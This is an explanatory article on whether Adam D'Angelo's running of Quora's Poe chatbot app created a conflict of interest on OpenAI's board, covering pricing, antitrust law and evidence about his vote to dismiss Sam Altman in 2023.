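# Adam D'Angelo, Quora's Poe and the dispute over a conflict of interest on OpenAI's board

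## D'Angelo's two roles and where Poe met OpenAI's products

Adam D'Angelo is an American internet entrepreneur and the longest-standing outside director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He has sat on its board since April 2018. Until November 2026 he was also chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. Since December 2022 Quora has run Poe, an app on which people talk to chatbots that use models from several AI companies, including OpenAI. Quora buys from the company that D'Angelo helps to govern and competes with it for paying users. On 17 November 2023 D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Commentators then argued that someone running Poe should never have been a director of OpenAI, and some suggested that Poe explained the dismissal.

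D'Angelo studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology and became Facebook's first chief technology officer. He left in 2008 and founded Quora the next year with Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer. D'Angelo told the news site Semafor in 2023 that the OpenAI board seat had attracted him partly because it would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI". When he took the seat, the two organisations had no customers in common. Quora used machine learning to rank what its users wrote, and OpenAI was a research laboratory. A year later, OpenAI (2019) still described its plan as developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products". The conflict arose later, as both businesses moved towards the same market.

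### What the board controlled in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit partnership under it to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, three specialists in nonprofit law, trace the chain of control in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The charity owned and controlled a holding company, which was general partner of the for-profit partnership and managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The charity's board therefore controlled all of these entities.

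Investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no board seat. A director with a conflict of interest therefore faced less of an outside check at OpenAI than at an ordinary company, where shareholders can object and replace directors.

The board was also small. John Loeber, who reconstructed its history from archived web pages and tax filings, found that it shrank from nine members to six during 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left and nobody replaced them. Fan and Nguyen, in a law-journal article on the affair, list the six at the time of the firing: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's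 Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner independent directors and said they held no equity in the company. Holding no equity in OpenAI does not rule out owning or running other businesses.

### How Poe works

Quora first tried using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write answers for its website. D'Angelo told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that the answers were often worse than the best human ones but came instantly. By August 2022 Quora had concluded that chat suited such a model better than a page of published answers did, and a small team started building a separate app.

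Poe subscribers pay Quora $20 a month and choose a bot from a menu. In autumn 2023, according to VentureBeat, the menu included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. When a user sends a message to a bot that runs on GPT-4, Poe passes it to OpenAI through its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's computers generate a reply, a step called inference, and send it back, and OpenAI charges Quora for it. Poe then displays the reply, so the user doesn't need a ChatGPT account. "Customers pay us and then we pay the AI labs," D'Angelo told Semafor.

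That made Quora a nontrivial customer of OpenAI. D'Angelo told a16z that Quora was spending millions of dollars on inference, mostly with the large model providers, though that total includes spending with OpenAI's competitors.

Poe also competed with OpenAI, since both OpenAI and Quora sold chatbot subscriptions at the same price. D'Angelo preferred to compare Poe with a web browser or a games console, on which every developer wants to appear, and he argued that AI labs gain customers by joining. The argument has some merit, since many companies sell both directly and through shops. But D'Angelo ran Quora while serving as a director of its supplier, an arrangement few shops have, and Poe's backers pitched it as more than another outlet. In *Investing in Quora and Poe*, Andreessen Horowitz's David George (2024) asked why anyone would use a platform with one model when $20 a month could buy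 a platform with all of them, a question that applied most obviously to ChatGPT, which offered only OpenAI's models.

D'Angelo had foreseen some of this. He told Semafor that AI companies often lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product and that Poe would fill this gap, but in the same answer he predicted that OpenAI would acquire that consumer DNA. His double role was also public, since TechRadar's *Quora wants to help you talk like ChatGPT* mentioned the board seat when Quora first announced Poe.

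### What OpenAI earned from the same user

List prices from 2023 show how far the two companies' interests diverged. A hypothetical user sends 200 messages a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input, including the earlier conversation, and receives 500 tokens of output per message. Tokens are the word fragments by which OpenAI bills API customers.

If the user subscribes to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI collects $20 a month, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023). If the user subscribes to Poe, Quora collects the $20 and owes OpenAI only for use of the API. Standard GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost $0.06, and a month of 200 such exchanges cost $12. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo at $0.01 and $0.03, which lowered the cost to $0.025 per exchange and $5 per month. The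 same day, it cut the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, to $0.001 and $0.002.

| The user's $20 goes to | Model used | OpenAI receives | Left for Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI's | $20.00 | nothing |
| Poe | GPT-4 | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| Poe | GPT-4 Turbo | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Poe | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new price | $0.40 | $19.60 |
| Poe | Claude only | nothing | $20.00 less Anthropic's charge |

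Quora's share is not profit, because it has to cover app-store fees, staff and payments to bot makers. But OpenAI's computing cost for the same messages on the same model is about equal through Poe or ChatGPT, so the difference in its revenue is roughly the difference in what it keeps. In every row, OpenAI keeps more if this user subscribes to ChatGPT.

The result reverses for heavy users. At 6 cents an exchange, the API bill passes $20 after 333 exchanges. Beyond that point, OpenAI earns more through Poe than through ChatGPT Plus, and Quora loses money on the subscriber. With GPT-4 Turbo, the threshold is 800 exchanges. The table also assumes that the user would otherwise have bought ChatGPT Plus. Someone who came to Poe for Claude and also tried GPT-4 brought OpenAI money it would not have had. Quora may also have paid less than list price, since D'Angelo told VentureBeat about negotiating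 contracts with providers. The example therefore can't establish whether Poe cost OpenAI money overall, but it does show that an OpenAI decision could move money to or from a director's company, since switching this one user from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo saved Quora $7 a month.

### From ChatGPT to the GPT Store

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a public preview in November 2022, and Bloomberg reported that it attracted a million users within days. Quora had by then been building Poe for about three months. D'Angelo announced an invitation-only test version for Apple's iOS the following month, and Gruber (2022) quoted the announcement on 21 December. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus on 1 February 2023, and Poe opened to the public the same month.

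Through most of 2023, Quora and OpenAI competed over chat subscriptions. In the autumn, both also set out to become marketplaces for chatbots made by other people. Poe had let outsiders create bots since April, and on 25 October, PYMNTS reported, Quora began a programme to pay them. On 6 November, OpenAI announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) promised a GPT Store "later this month" and said that builders would be able to earn money from it in the coming months. The board dismissed Altman eleven days after the announcement.

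OpenAI postponed the store to December and then to January, as OODA Loop noted, and opened it on 10 January 2024. The day before, Quora announced $75 million in new funding, led by Andreessen Horowitz. The money was to attract and pay people who build bots on Poe, according to *Quora Raises $75M From a16z* (2024). Analytics India Magazine put the resulting valuation at $500 million, which Quora acknowledged was below its earlier peak; investors had valued the company at about $2 billion in 2019. George joined Quora's board. Andreessen Horowitz was also an investor in OpenAI, so it now had stakes in both competitors, though it had no say in OpenAI's governance.

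The two marketplaces compare as follows.

| | Poe's creator programme | GPTs and the GPT Store |
|---|---|---|
| Models available | Several companies' models, plus any model a developer connects | OpenAI's only |
| Making a bot | Instructions written on Poe, or a developer's own server linked to it | Instructions, uploaded knowledge and tools such as web search, with no coding |
| Price to the user | $20 a month | Paid ChatGPT plans only at opening (Plus: $20 a month) |
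| Finding a bot | Discovery within the app | Search, categories, a leaderboard and featured picks |
| Pay for builders | From October 2023, a share of the revenue from subscribers a bot brings in | Promised by usage; not yet running when the store opened |
| Builder's own charge | A fee per message, announced in autumn 2023 but not yet available | None |
| Number made by January 2024 | Over 1 million bots | Over 3 million GPTs |

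Poe and OpenAI's products overlapped most in the simplest kind of bot, a set of instructions added to an existing model. Someone could build a language tutor on either platform, and *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* (2024) noted how similar OpenAI's plan for paying builders was to Quora's. Unlike OpenAI, Poe offered models from other companies and let developers bring their own. OpenAI had greater reach, and its users made three times as many GPTs in two months as Poe's users had made bots since the spring, though the count in OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* includes GPTs that were never shared.

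When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, OpenAI had announced the store, a searchable marketplace for GPTs, but not opened it. Paying ChatGPT users had been able to make GPTs and share them publicly since 6 November, so part of the competition was already live. The payments were not ready either, and VentureBeat reported that this was still the case in January. Any argument that the store influenced D'Angelo's vote has to rest on what he expected it to do to Poe, since it could not yet have taken any business away.

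### Two conflicts and two questions

A director has a competitive conflict when he or she has an interest in a business that competes with the company. Poe's subscription competed with ChatGPT Plus, and its creator programme competed with the GPT Store. A transactional conflict exists when the director's business buys from the company, sells to it or partners with it, and Quora was a paying customer of OpenAI's API. D'Angelo had both kinds of conflict. Quora gained as a customer when OpenAI released a better or cheaper model, but it stood to lose as a competitor when OpenAI used that model to improve its own app.

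The usual remedy short of resignation is recusal, in which the director stays on the board but does not discuss or vote on matters in which he or she has an interest. OpenAI had a recusal rule. Under the terms it published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might clash with the charity's mission. D'Angelo held no stake, so the rule left him free to vote. As published, it covered directors who would profit if OpenAI earned more, but not a director whose other company might profit if OpenAI earned less.

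Much of the commentary since 2023 has treated two separate questions as one. The eligibility question is whether someone running Poe should have sat on OpenAI's board at all, whatever he did there. It depends mainly on what the two companies sold and to whom, and most of that is public. The motive question is whether Poe's interests influenced D'Angelo's vote to remove Altman, and price lists and launch dates are at best circumstantial evidence for that. A director who should not be on a board can still vote honestly. Writing the day after the firing, Loeber distinguished the two questions. He thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he started work on Poe, an app "partially leveraging and partially competing with OpenAI", but wrote that he was not accusing any director of having acted on a conflict.

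## Should he have left the board? The case for resignation and the case for recusal

Loeber argued for resignation by comparing D'Angelo with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, citing conflicts with his investments. As far as Loeber could tell, D'Angelo was spending all his time on Poe, which made his conflict more direct than Hoffman's. *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023), a column from later that month, called Poe D'Angelo's "pet project". The technology writer Nathan Baschez called Poe a direct competitor of ChatGPT in a post.

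Loeber also objected that two other directors, Toner and McCauley, both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he thought made their votes too predictable. He would have asked at least McCauley to give up her seat. By his count, half of the six directors had a conflict.

### The argument for resigning

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Poe competes with products that OpenAI sells.
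2. OpenAI's directors learn of confidential plans that a competitor could use.
3. Recusal cannot solve the problem, because almost everything OpenAI's board decides concerns AI and so affects Poe.

If all three hold, whoever runs Poe has to choose between Quora and the board seat.

Poe's subscription overlaps with ChatGPT Plus enough to establish that the two compete, but it is less clear how much competition disqualifies a director. Meyer (2023) asked corporate governance specialists about the general problem in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," said Charles Elson, founding director of a governance centre at the University of Delaware. Elson added that the case for leaving gets stronger as the potential competition grows. Nell Minow, vice chair of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, doubted that skipping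 particular briefings or votes would help, since "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy".

Both were discussing directors other than D'Angelo: Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board after co-founding the chatbot maker Inflection AI; Marc Andreessen, a Meta director whose investment firm backed several of Meta's AI rivals; and John Doerr, an Alphabet director who chaired a firm with a stake in a competitor of Google Cloud. If anything, their reasoning applies more strongly to D'Angelo. OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, has no large business outside AI, and D'Angelo ran the competing company himself, whereas Andreessen and Doerr were investors.

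The premise about recusal is the most open to challenge. D'Angelo could have left the room when the board discussed API prices, ChatGPT subscriptions or the GPT Store. A decision on when to release a new model also affected Poe, both as a customer and as a competitor. But the board's work on safety procedures, the charity's control of the business and the appointment of new directors affected Poe only remotely. If remote effects counted, nobody working in AI could sit on OpenAI's board. Minow's point is persuasive for product strategy, which was a growing part of OpenAI's business by 2023, but much less so for the rest of a charity board's work.

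### What directors could learn

Directors who recuse themselves from a vote still know what they have already seen. In a deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, Toner said, for example, that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, months before its release (excerpted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Quora's small team began building Poe at about the same time.

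The coincidence illustrates the concern behind the case for resignation. While deciding whether to build a chatbot business, D'Angelo had early sight of the model that would become one of its main attractions, and no later recusal could take that knowledge away. The coincidence does not show that he used what he saw, because Quora's experiments with GPT-3, which OpenAI already sold, explain the timing well enough.

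The directors may have known very little about product launches, however. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Fortune (2024) reported the claim among several blows to Altman's reputation, and McCauley agreed in her deposition that the failure to inform the board was one reason for dismissing him. If the board was not told, D'Angelo's seat gave him no warning of the launch that mattered most to Poe. But Toner was describing the whole board, so her remark is weaker evidence of what D'Angelo himself had heard.

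It is also an awkward defence of his eligibility, since it relies on management having kept the board uninformed, which the directors considered a serious fault. A board that did its job properly would have known about ChatGPT beforehand, and so would D'Angelo. Eligibility for a seat depends on what a director is entitled to see, even if this board saw less.

### Did OpenAI apply one standard?

Other directors had left over conflicts of interest. OpenAI cited potential conflicts when Musk left in February 2018, though Loeber notes that journalists reported a failed takeover attempt. Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber found no public announcement of his departure from the time.

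Hoffman's departure is the closest precedent, and his public explanation differs from the private one. Malay Mail (2023) reported him saying that Greylock, his venture capital firm, was funding companies, such as the presentation maker Tome, that paid for OpenAI's tools. In a passage that NECN quoted, he wondered whether his seat might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement", meaning better treatment for his companies than for other customers. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Hoffman played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company was largely for the benefit of his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

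Messages from October 2022 support the view that Inflection mattered more than Greylock's customers. In Heath's excerpts, Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed because Hoffman had founded "a direct competitor". Altman called Hoffman a generally good board member who had made a careless decision. Hoffman still stayed on the board for at least a few months after that exchange.

| Director | Outside interest | Did that business train its own models? | Did it pay OpenAI? | Outcome |
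|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Wife a co-founder of Anthropic | Yes | Not reported | Left in autumn 2021 |
| Hoffman | Co-founder of Inflection; partner at Greylock | Inflection did | Some Greylock companies did | Left in early 2023 |
| D'Angelo | Founder and chief executive of Quora | No | Yes | Stayed |

A rule Toner described in her deposition would explain the difference. She said the directors discussed which conflicts were acceptable between summer 2022 and April 2023, and decided that close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's was not. That rule covered Inflection and Anthropic but not Quora.

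The rule is a weak defence of D'Angelo for two reasons. Karnofsky left before the board adopted it, so it cannot have been the reason for his departure, although it would have led to the same result. It also covers competition in making models but not in selling them to the public. That was reasonable for a research laboratory, but by the spring of 2023 OpenAI had a consumer subscription, and a company could take its customers without training a model. Hoffman's public reason for leaving would have applied even more strongly to D'Angelo, who ran one of OpenAI's customers rather than only investing in them.

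Toner testified that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. Toner replied that Quora did not meet the standard they had discussed. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's position as both customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before taking it further. She said she later learned that Altman had either never had that conversation or had used it only to object that Poe offered models from Anthropic.

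Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely. The shifting reasons support her reading. But each of the three complaints describes a real part of D'Angelo's conflict, and Altman made the first about two months after Poe and ChatGPT Plus both opened to the public. His objection may have been both genuine and convenient. Toner was also recalling the dispute two years later, and she had taken D'Angelo's side in it.

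The board also did not know about every conflict it might have ruled on. Toner testified that Altman, whom OpenAI then treated as an independent director, had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. His ownership came out after D'Angelo heard investors discussing the fund at a dinner and asked how it worked. By April 2023 OpenAI had a standard for conflicts, but it was recent and narrow, and it depended on directors disclosing their interests.

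### The case for staying and recusing

Most boards would not have required D'Angelo to resign. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, described the usual procedure to Meyer. The director discloses the conflict, and the board decides how to handle it. The board can ask the director to give up one of the two positions, but it usually lets the director keep both and leave the room when the conflict "really comes into play". Chia acknowledged the objection that such a director still knows too much about both companies.

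Companies often recruit directors because they know the industry, according to David Berger, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and each board has to decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk that someone will misuse confidential information. Berger said that Silicon Valley tolerates more of this risk than the rest of the country and credits some of its growth to knowledge passing between companies. D'Angelo was useful for this kind of knowledge, since he had run a consumer internet company for over a decade and OpenAI had just become one. But this approach relies heavily on the director's character to protect confidential information, and outsiders cannot check that.

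Semafor made a similar case for keeping Hoffman, arguing that a start-up may do better with an apparently conflicted board than with an inexperienced one. It noted that Hoffman did not run Inflection from day to day and that the company's failure would not have materially affected his wealth or reputation, so he had little incentive to misuse his seat. These reasons do not apply well to D'Angelo, who ran Quora and whose main project was its new product.

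The principal evidence that D'Angelo handled the conflict properly comes from Altman. On 29 November 2023, as OpenAI confirmed his return as chief executive, Altman (2023) wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear with him and the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate", and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. Altman added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that the board had found it helpful to have a customer's view.

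Altman had good reasons to make peace. During the negotiations over his return, his side had sought the board's immediate resignation, and D'Angelo stayed as part of the compromise. *‘Strong, strong no’* (2026), a news report on Altman's messages with Microsoft's leaders, shows that he proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. When he defended D'Angelo, he was defending a board he had suggested, which was about to oversee a review of his dismissal. But D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him twelve days earlier, and if Altman had believed that D'Angelo had abused his position, he could have said nothing and let the critics continue. His willingness to vouch for D'Angelo therefore deserves some weight.

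Toner's testimony supports Altman's claim about disclosure, since the directors knew about Poe and argued over it. His claim that D'Angelo offered to leave is harder to reconcile with her account. If Altman told the board in April that the conflict had grown too large, at least one director had thought D'Angelo's departure necessary, yet D'Angelo stayed. Both accounts could be true if the offer depended on the whole board's agreement, which Altman failed to get. Even so, Altman's statement left out that he was the one who had asked for D'Angelo's departure.

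The claim about recusal has the least support. Altman named no meeting, subject or vote from which D'Angelo had withdrawn, and the published excerpts from Toner's and McCauley's depositions mention none. No specific recusal appears to be on the public record. D'Angelo may have recused himself without any public record of it, because OpenAI does not publish its board's minutes. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether "when appropriate" covered the GPT Store and API prices or only Quora's own contracts.

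Altman also answered only half of the criticism. His point about customer representation addresses the transactional conflict, since a large buyer can tell a board what buyers need, but it doesn't explain why the board should include someone who sells a competing subscription. Meyer found a similar gap in the documents that public companies send to shareholders, which report directors' transactions with the company but not their competing interests, because American rules require only the former.

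### What antitrust law requires

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust statute of 1914, prohibits "interlocking directorates", in which one person helps to run two competitors. It has no exemption for private companies, although Meyer wrote that it applies only to publicly traded corporations, which would exclude both Quora and OpenAI. The U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024) forbids anyone to serve as a director or officer of "any two corporations" that compete, other than banks, if each is large enough. Enforcement has extended to a private company, Epic Games, where the Chinese technology group Tencent removed two directors from the board in December 2024 after scrutiny from the Justice Department.

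Under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, two companies are competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. An agreement between Quora and OpenAI to fix the price of chatbot subscriptions would probably break it. D'Angelo was an officer of Quora and a director of OpenAI's charity, but ChatGPT belonged to a business that the charity controlled. A court would have to decide whether that control made the charity a competitor.

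Each company would also need more than a minimum amount of capital, surplus and undivided profits, a measure of what it has accumulated rather than of its sales. The threshold was $48,559,000 in January 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised it to $54,402,000 for 2026. Quora is private, so it is uncertain whether it meets the threshold.

The statute then exempts companies that compete only slightly. It applies these tests to "competitive sales", meaning a company's yearly revenue from products that compete with the other's. An overlap is lawful if any one of the following is true:

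- either company's competitive sales are below a fixed amount, which was $4,855,900 in January 2025 and is $5,440,200 for 2026;
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- both companies' competitive sales are below 4% of their total sales.

A Poe subscriber who pays $20 a month for a full year brings in $240. On the January 2025 figure, Quora would have lost the first exemption at about 20,200 such subscribers, a small number for a consumer app.

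None of this obliged D'Angelo to resign before Altman's dismissal. The law counts sales in the last completed financial year, and in 2022 Poe was still an invitation-only test. It also gives a director who was eligible when elected one year to leave after a change makes them ineligible. D'Angelo joined in 2018, before the companies competed, and even counting from Poe's first test version in December 2022, the year had not run out when Altman was dismissed on 17 November 2023. From 2024 onwards neither rule protects him so clearly, and his eligibility would depend on Quora's accounts and on how a court treated OpenAI's structure.

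Where Section 8 does apply, recusal is no defence. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in *Musk v. Altman*, explains that the overlap is unlawful even without proof that it harmed competition, because the aim is to remove the opportunity and temptation to coordinate. The agencies added that resignation may not end the harm, because companies can keep using sensitive information they obtained through a shared director. This reasoning is close to Minow's, but it is based on a statute.

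No regulator appears to have raised Section 8 over D'Angelo's seat. The agencies' filing concerned Musk's allegations about Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been a non-voting member of OpenAI's board. The agencies took no position on the facts and did not mention D'Angelo. Andrew Forman, a Justice Department antitrust official, separately said that the department was watching for AI rivals that share directors, according to CDO Magazine. In May 2026, the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

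## Whether Poe influenced the vote to fire Altman

The suspicion starts with timing. OpenAI announced the removal of Altman, the chief executive behind the GPT Store, eleven days after unveiling the store, a rival to Poe's creator programme. D'Angelo had voted to remove him. The directors had made the decision the day before the announcement, on 16 November, when D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever signed the termination document, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

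D'Angelo's vote was also necessary, because the other three directors who voted to fire Altman needed a fourth for a majority on the six-member board. He may have had a further reason to want Altman gone. According to Toner, Altman had wanted D'Angelo off the board in April. If D'Angelo knew this, he may have doubted that he could keep both Quora and his seat while Altman ran OpenAI.

The accusation seems to have circulated mainly as speculation on X. Field recalls that the board's vague announcement set off a long list of conspiracy theories there. People who wrote about Poe under their own names, such as Loeber and Baschez, tended to describe the conflict without alleging that D'Angelo had acted on it. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) mentioned the planned marketplace as part of OpenAI's commercial growth, which could have worried the whole board. Bloomberg's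 profile of D'Angelo, as summarized in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo*, noted that he ran a competitor of ChatGPT, which bears more on his eligibility for the board than on his motive.

D'Angelo does not appear to have said publicly what part, if any, Poe played in his vote.

### The reasons the directors gave

In a statement on 17 November, quoted that day in Tsai's (2023) *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, the board said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities, but it gave no example. Two days later the directors added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They said little after that, and *OpenAI's board needs to say something*, a column of 29 November, complained about their silence. These statements are weak evidence of D'Angelo's motive, because he was one of the four people defending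 the decision and a board with a bad reason for acting would be unlikely to announce it.

Private messages from that weekend are more useful. Mira Murati, the OpenAI chief technology officer whom the board had made interim chief executive, texted Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. She said they did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build). Murati was by then hoping for Altman's return and had no reason to make the board's motives look better than they were. If she had thought a director was protecting his own chatbot business, this would have been a good time to tell Altman. But she was describing the directors as a group, and D'Angelo would not have told her about any commercial motive.

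Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. She said he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already talking seriously about firing him.

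*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, gives an older example. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

Toner was defending her own decision, and she was the director Altman had tried to remove. She could report what D'Angelo said in their discussions but not what he kept to himself. Still, D'Angelo had discovered that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which gave him a reason to distrust Altman that was unrelated to Poe.

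### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship between the board and Altman and a loss of trust. They ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

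Taylor and Summers had not voted on the dismissal, so they had less to defend than Toner did. But they sat on the board with D'Angelo and oversaw Altman, which gave them reasons to want the dispute settled. OpenAI's account of the causes did not mention any director's outside business, and it is unclear whether the lawyers asked about Poe.

OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusion. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* summarises a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that described the review as narrowed to possible crimes. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review's integrity could make another one necessary. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported for The Verge that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the law firm had not told the public what really happened. Zilis has children with Musk, who was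 suing OpenAI, so she was not a neutral critic.

Even if the finding is right, D'Angelo could have voted to fire Altman both because he had lost trust in him and because he was worried about the GPT Store.

### Who asked for Sutskever's memo

The most specific evidence about D'Angelo's part comes from Sutskever, whom Musk's lawyers questioned under oath on 1 October 2025. Before the firing, Sutskever had sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Asked which director had requested it, Sutskever said "most likely" D'Angelo. He remembered D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots, but said all three directors might have made the request together and that he could not remember when.

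D'Angelo probably helped assemble the case against Altman as well as voting on it. That is consistent with either motive, since someone who wanted Altman gone to benefit Poe would have looked for evidence, and so would a careful director who had just heard a serious complaint from the chief scientist.

The order of events favours the view that Poe did not influence D'Angelo's vote. Sutskever said that he had told the three directors his view of Altman before sending them the memo, and that he thought termination was appropriate. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until departures had left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner also said at the trial that the process started when Sutskever approached the directors. On both accounts, D'Angelo was responding to someone else's complaint.

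The memo's contents also do not suggest that Poe influenced the vote. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from Murati, and the episodes the lawyers went through with him included Altman's conduct at his previous employer and rivalries between executives. About another, Sutskever had written that Altman misrepresented a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before an internal safety board. GPT-4 Turbo reduced what Quora paid per message, so a director concerned only with Quora's costs would have wanted it released without delay.

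How the directors used the memo leaves more room for doubt. Sutskever had suggested people they could interview, but he recalled no discussion of interviewing them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. A director who wanted a pretext would have had little reason to investigate further. But Sutskever explained the secrecy differently, saying that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had known about them.

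Sutskever had no obvious reason to protect D'Angelo. He later regretted his part in the affair, and naming D'Angelo spread the responsibility. He also kept a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Those interests might have made him reluctant to damage the company, but they do not explain why he would invent a request for screenshots. His vague memory of the request is a larger problem for his account.

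### The 2026 trial

Most of the trial testimony on the firing repeated the directors' earlier explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors attributed the removal to a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. According to Fortune (2026), he said he later supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that her concerns were entirely about management.

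The exhibits added little about D'Angelo. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, which covers documents released up to 1 May 2026, includes an April 2018 email in which Zilis told Musk that D'Angelo was likely to take Musk's seat on the board. Field's account of the later exhibits mentions D'Angelo's signature and his part in the talks over Altman's return, but no message in which he discusses Poe.

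This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither side had much reason to bring up Poe. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and it helped them if the directors who fired him appeared principled. OpenAI's lawyers did ask Sutskever about other possible outside interests, including Toner's links to Open Philanthropy and contacts between directors and Anthropic. But D'Angelo was still on OpenAI's board, and attacking his motives would have embarrassed the company. The jury also did not need to decide why the board had acted. KTVU reported that jurors accepted the defence that Musk had sued too late.

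### Does the suspicion fit the events?

If the announcement of GPTs caused the firing, the campaign against Altman should have begun after 6 November. Most of it began earlier.

| Date | Dispute over Altman | Poe and OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Murati writes a list of complaints about his management | Quora is building Poe |
| Winter 2022 | Altman misstates the safety approvals for GPT-4 | Quora releases a test version of Poe |
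| During 2023 | Departures leave a board less friendly to Altman | Poe and ChatGPT Plus open to the public |
| October 2023 | Toner's paper appears, and Altman then tries to remove her | Quora starts paying bot makers |
| 6 November 2023 | | OpenAI announces GPTs |
| 16 November 2023 | Four directors sign the termination document | |

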